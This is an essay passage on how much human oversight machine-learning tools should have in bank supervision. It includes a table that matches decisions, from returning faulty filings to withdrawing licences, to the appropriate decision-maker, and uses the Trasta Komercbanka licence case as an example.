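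"Autonomy" here refers to the staff, not the machine, so the checklist doesn't cover which decisions a program may take. Of its four questions, only the one on accountability might expose the problem with a project to withdraw licences automatically. The toolkit's advice on governance is more useful here. Bains and colleagues recommend matching oversight to impact. The unit that uses a low-impact tool can be responsible for it, a team from several departments should oversee tools of intermediate impact, and a board committee might have to approve the most important ones.

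Combining that idea with the questions about data and consequences gives a rough order for decisions in bank supervision:

| Decision | Harm if it is wrong | Can the authority undo it? | Evidence for testing a model | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send back a return that does not add up | A few hours' work | Yes, within days | Plenty of known errors | Program, with staff checking a sample |
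| Rank banks for analysts to review | Wasted time, or a weak bank overlooked | Yes, unless the bank fails first | Later outcomes, but few failures | Program, at a threshold the head of supervision sets |
| Bring an inspection forward | Weeks of staff time | Mostly | What inspectors find | Supervisor, using the ranking |
| Stop dividends below a legal capital minimum | Lost income, worried investors | Yes, the bank can pay later | Not needed, since the figure is verifiable | Law, with a person to hear objections |
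| Raise one bank's capital requirement | Less lending, or too thin a cushion | Partly, at the next review | Very little on what the increase would cause | Supervisors and a committee |
| Reject a proposed director | A damaged career, or a badly run bank | Rarely in practice | Few cases with a known right answer | A person who has read the file and heard the candidate |
| Withdraw a licence | The bank closes | Hardly ever | Very few cases, all different | The authority's highest decision-making body |

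Whether a person should make a decision depends on more than how much is at stake. Stopping dividends can cost shareholders millions, but an automatic rule works because the trigger is a matter of fact and the bank can pay the money out later. The decision to reject a director needs a person far more, even though it involves much less money.

Withdrawing a bank's licence should be the last decision handed to machine learning, because a bank that wins its appeal may still be unable to recover. The ECB withdrew the licence of Trasta Komercbanka, a Latvian bank, in March 2016, and a court in Riga ordered its liquidation within two weeks. The liquidator then dismissed the lawyer who was challenging the withdrawal. It took until November 2019 for the Court of Justice to rule that the bank's challenge could continue. Even if the bank had gone on to win, it could hardly have expected its customers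 to return after more than three and a half years.

The second row is less safe than it looks, because if the ranking puts a weak bank at the bottom, nobody makes a decision about that bank. The program therefore still needs routine inspections and random checks.

A tool should also get the level of oversight that suits the most serious decision it informs. If supervisors use a document search's list of unresolved findings to justify withdrawing a licence, a missed document could matter as much as a wrong vote in the committee. The search tool therefore needs testing to the standard of the table's bottom row, even though document search seems to belong near the top.

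To stop staff from gradually using a tool for more serious decisions as they come to trust it, an authority could require fresh approval each time the tool starts to inform a more serious kind of decision. It could also run one review cycle a year without the tool. That would take some staff time, but the authority would find out whether its people could still do the work if they had to switch the tool off.
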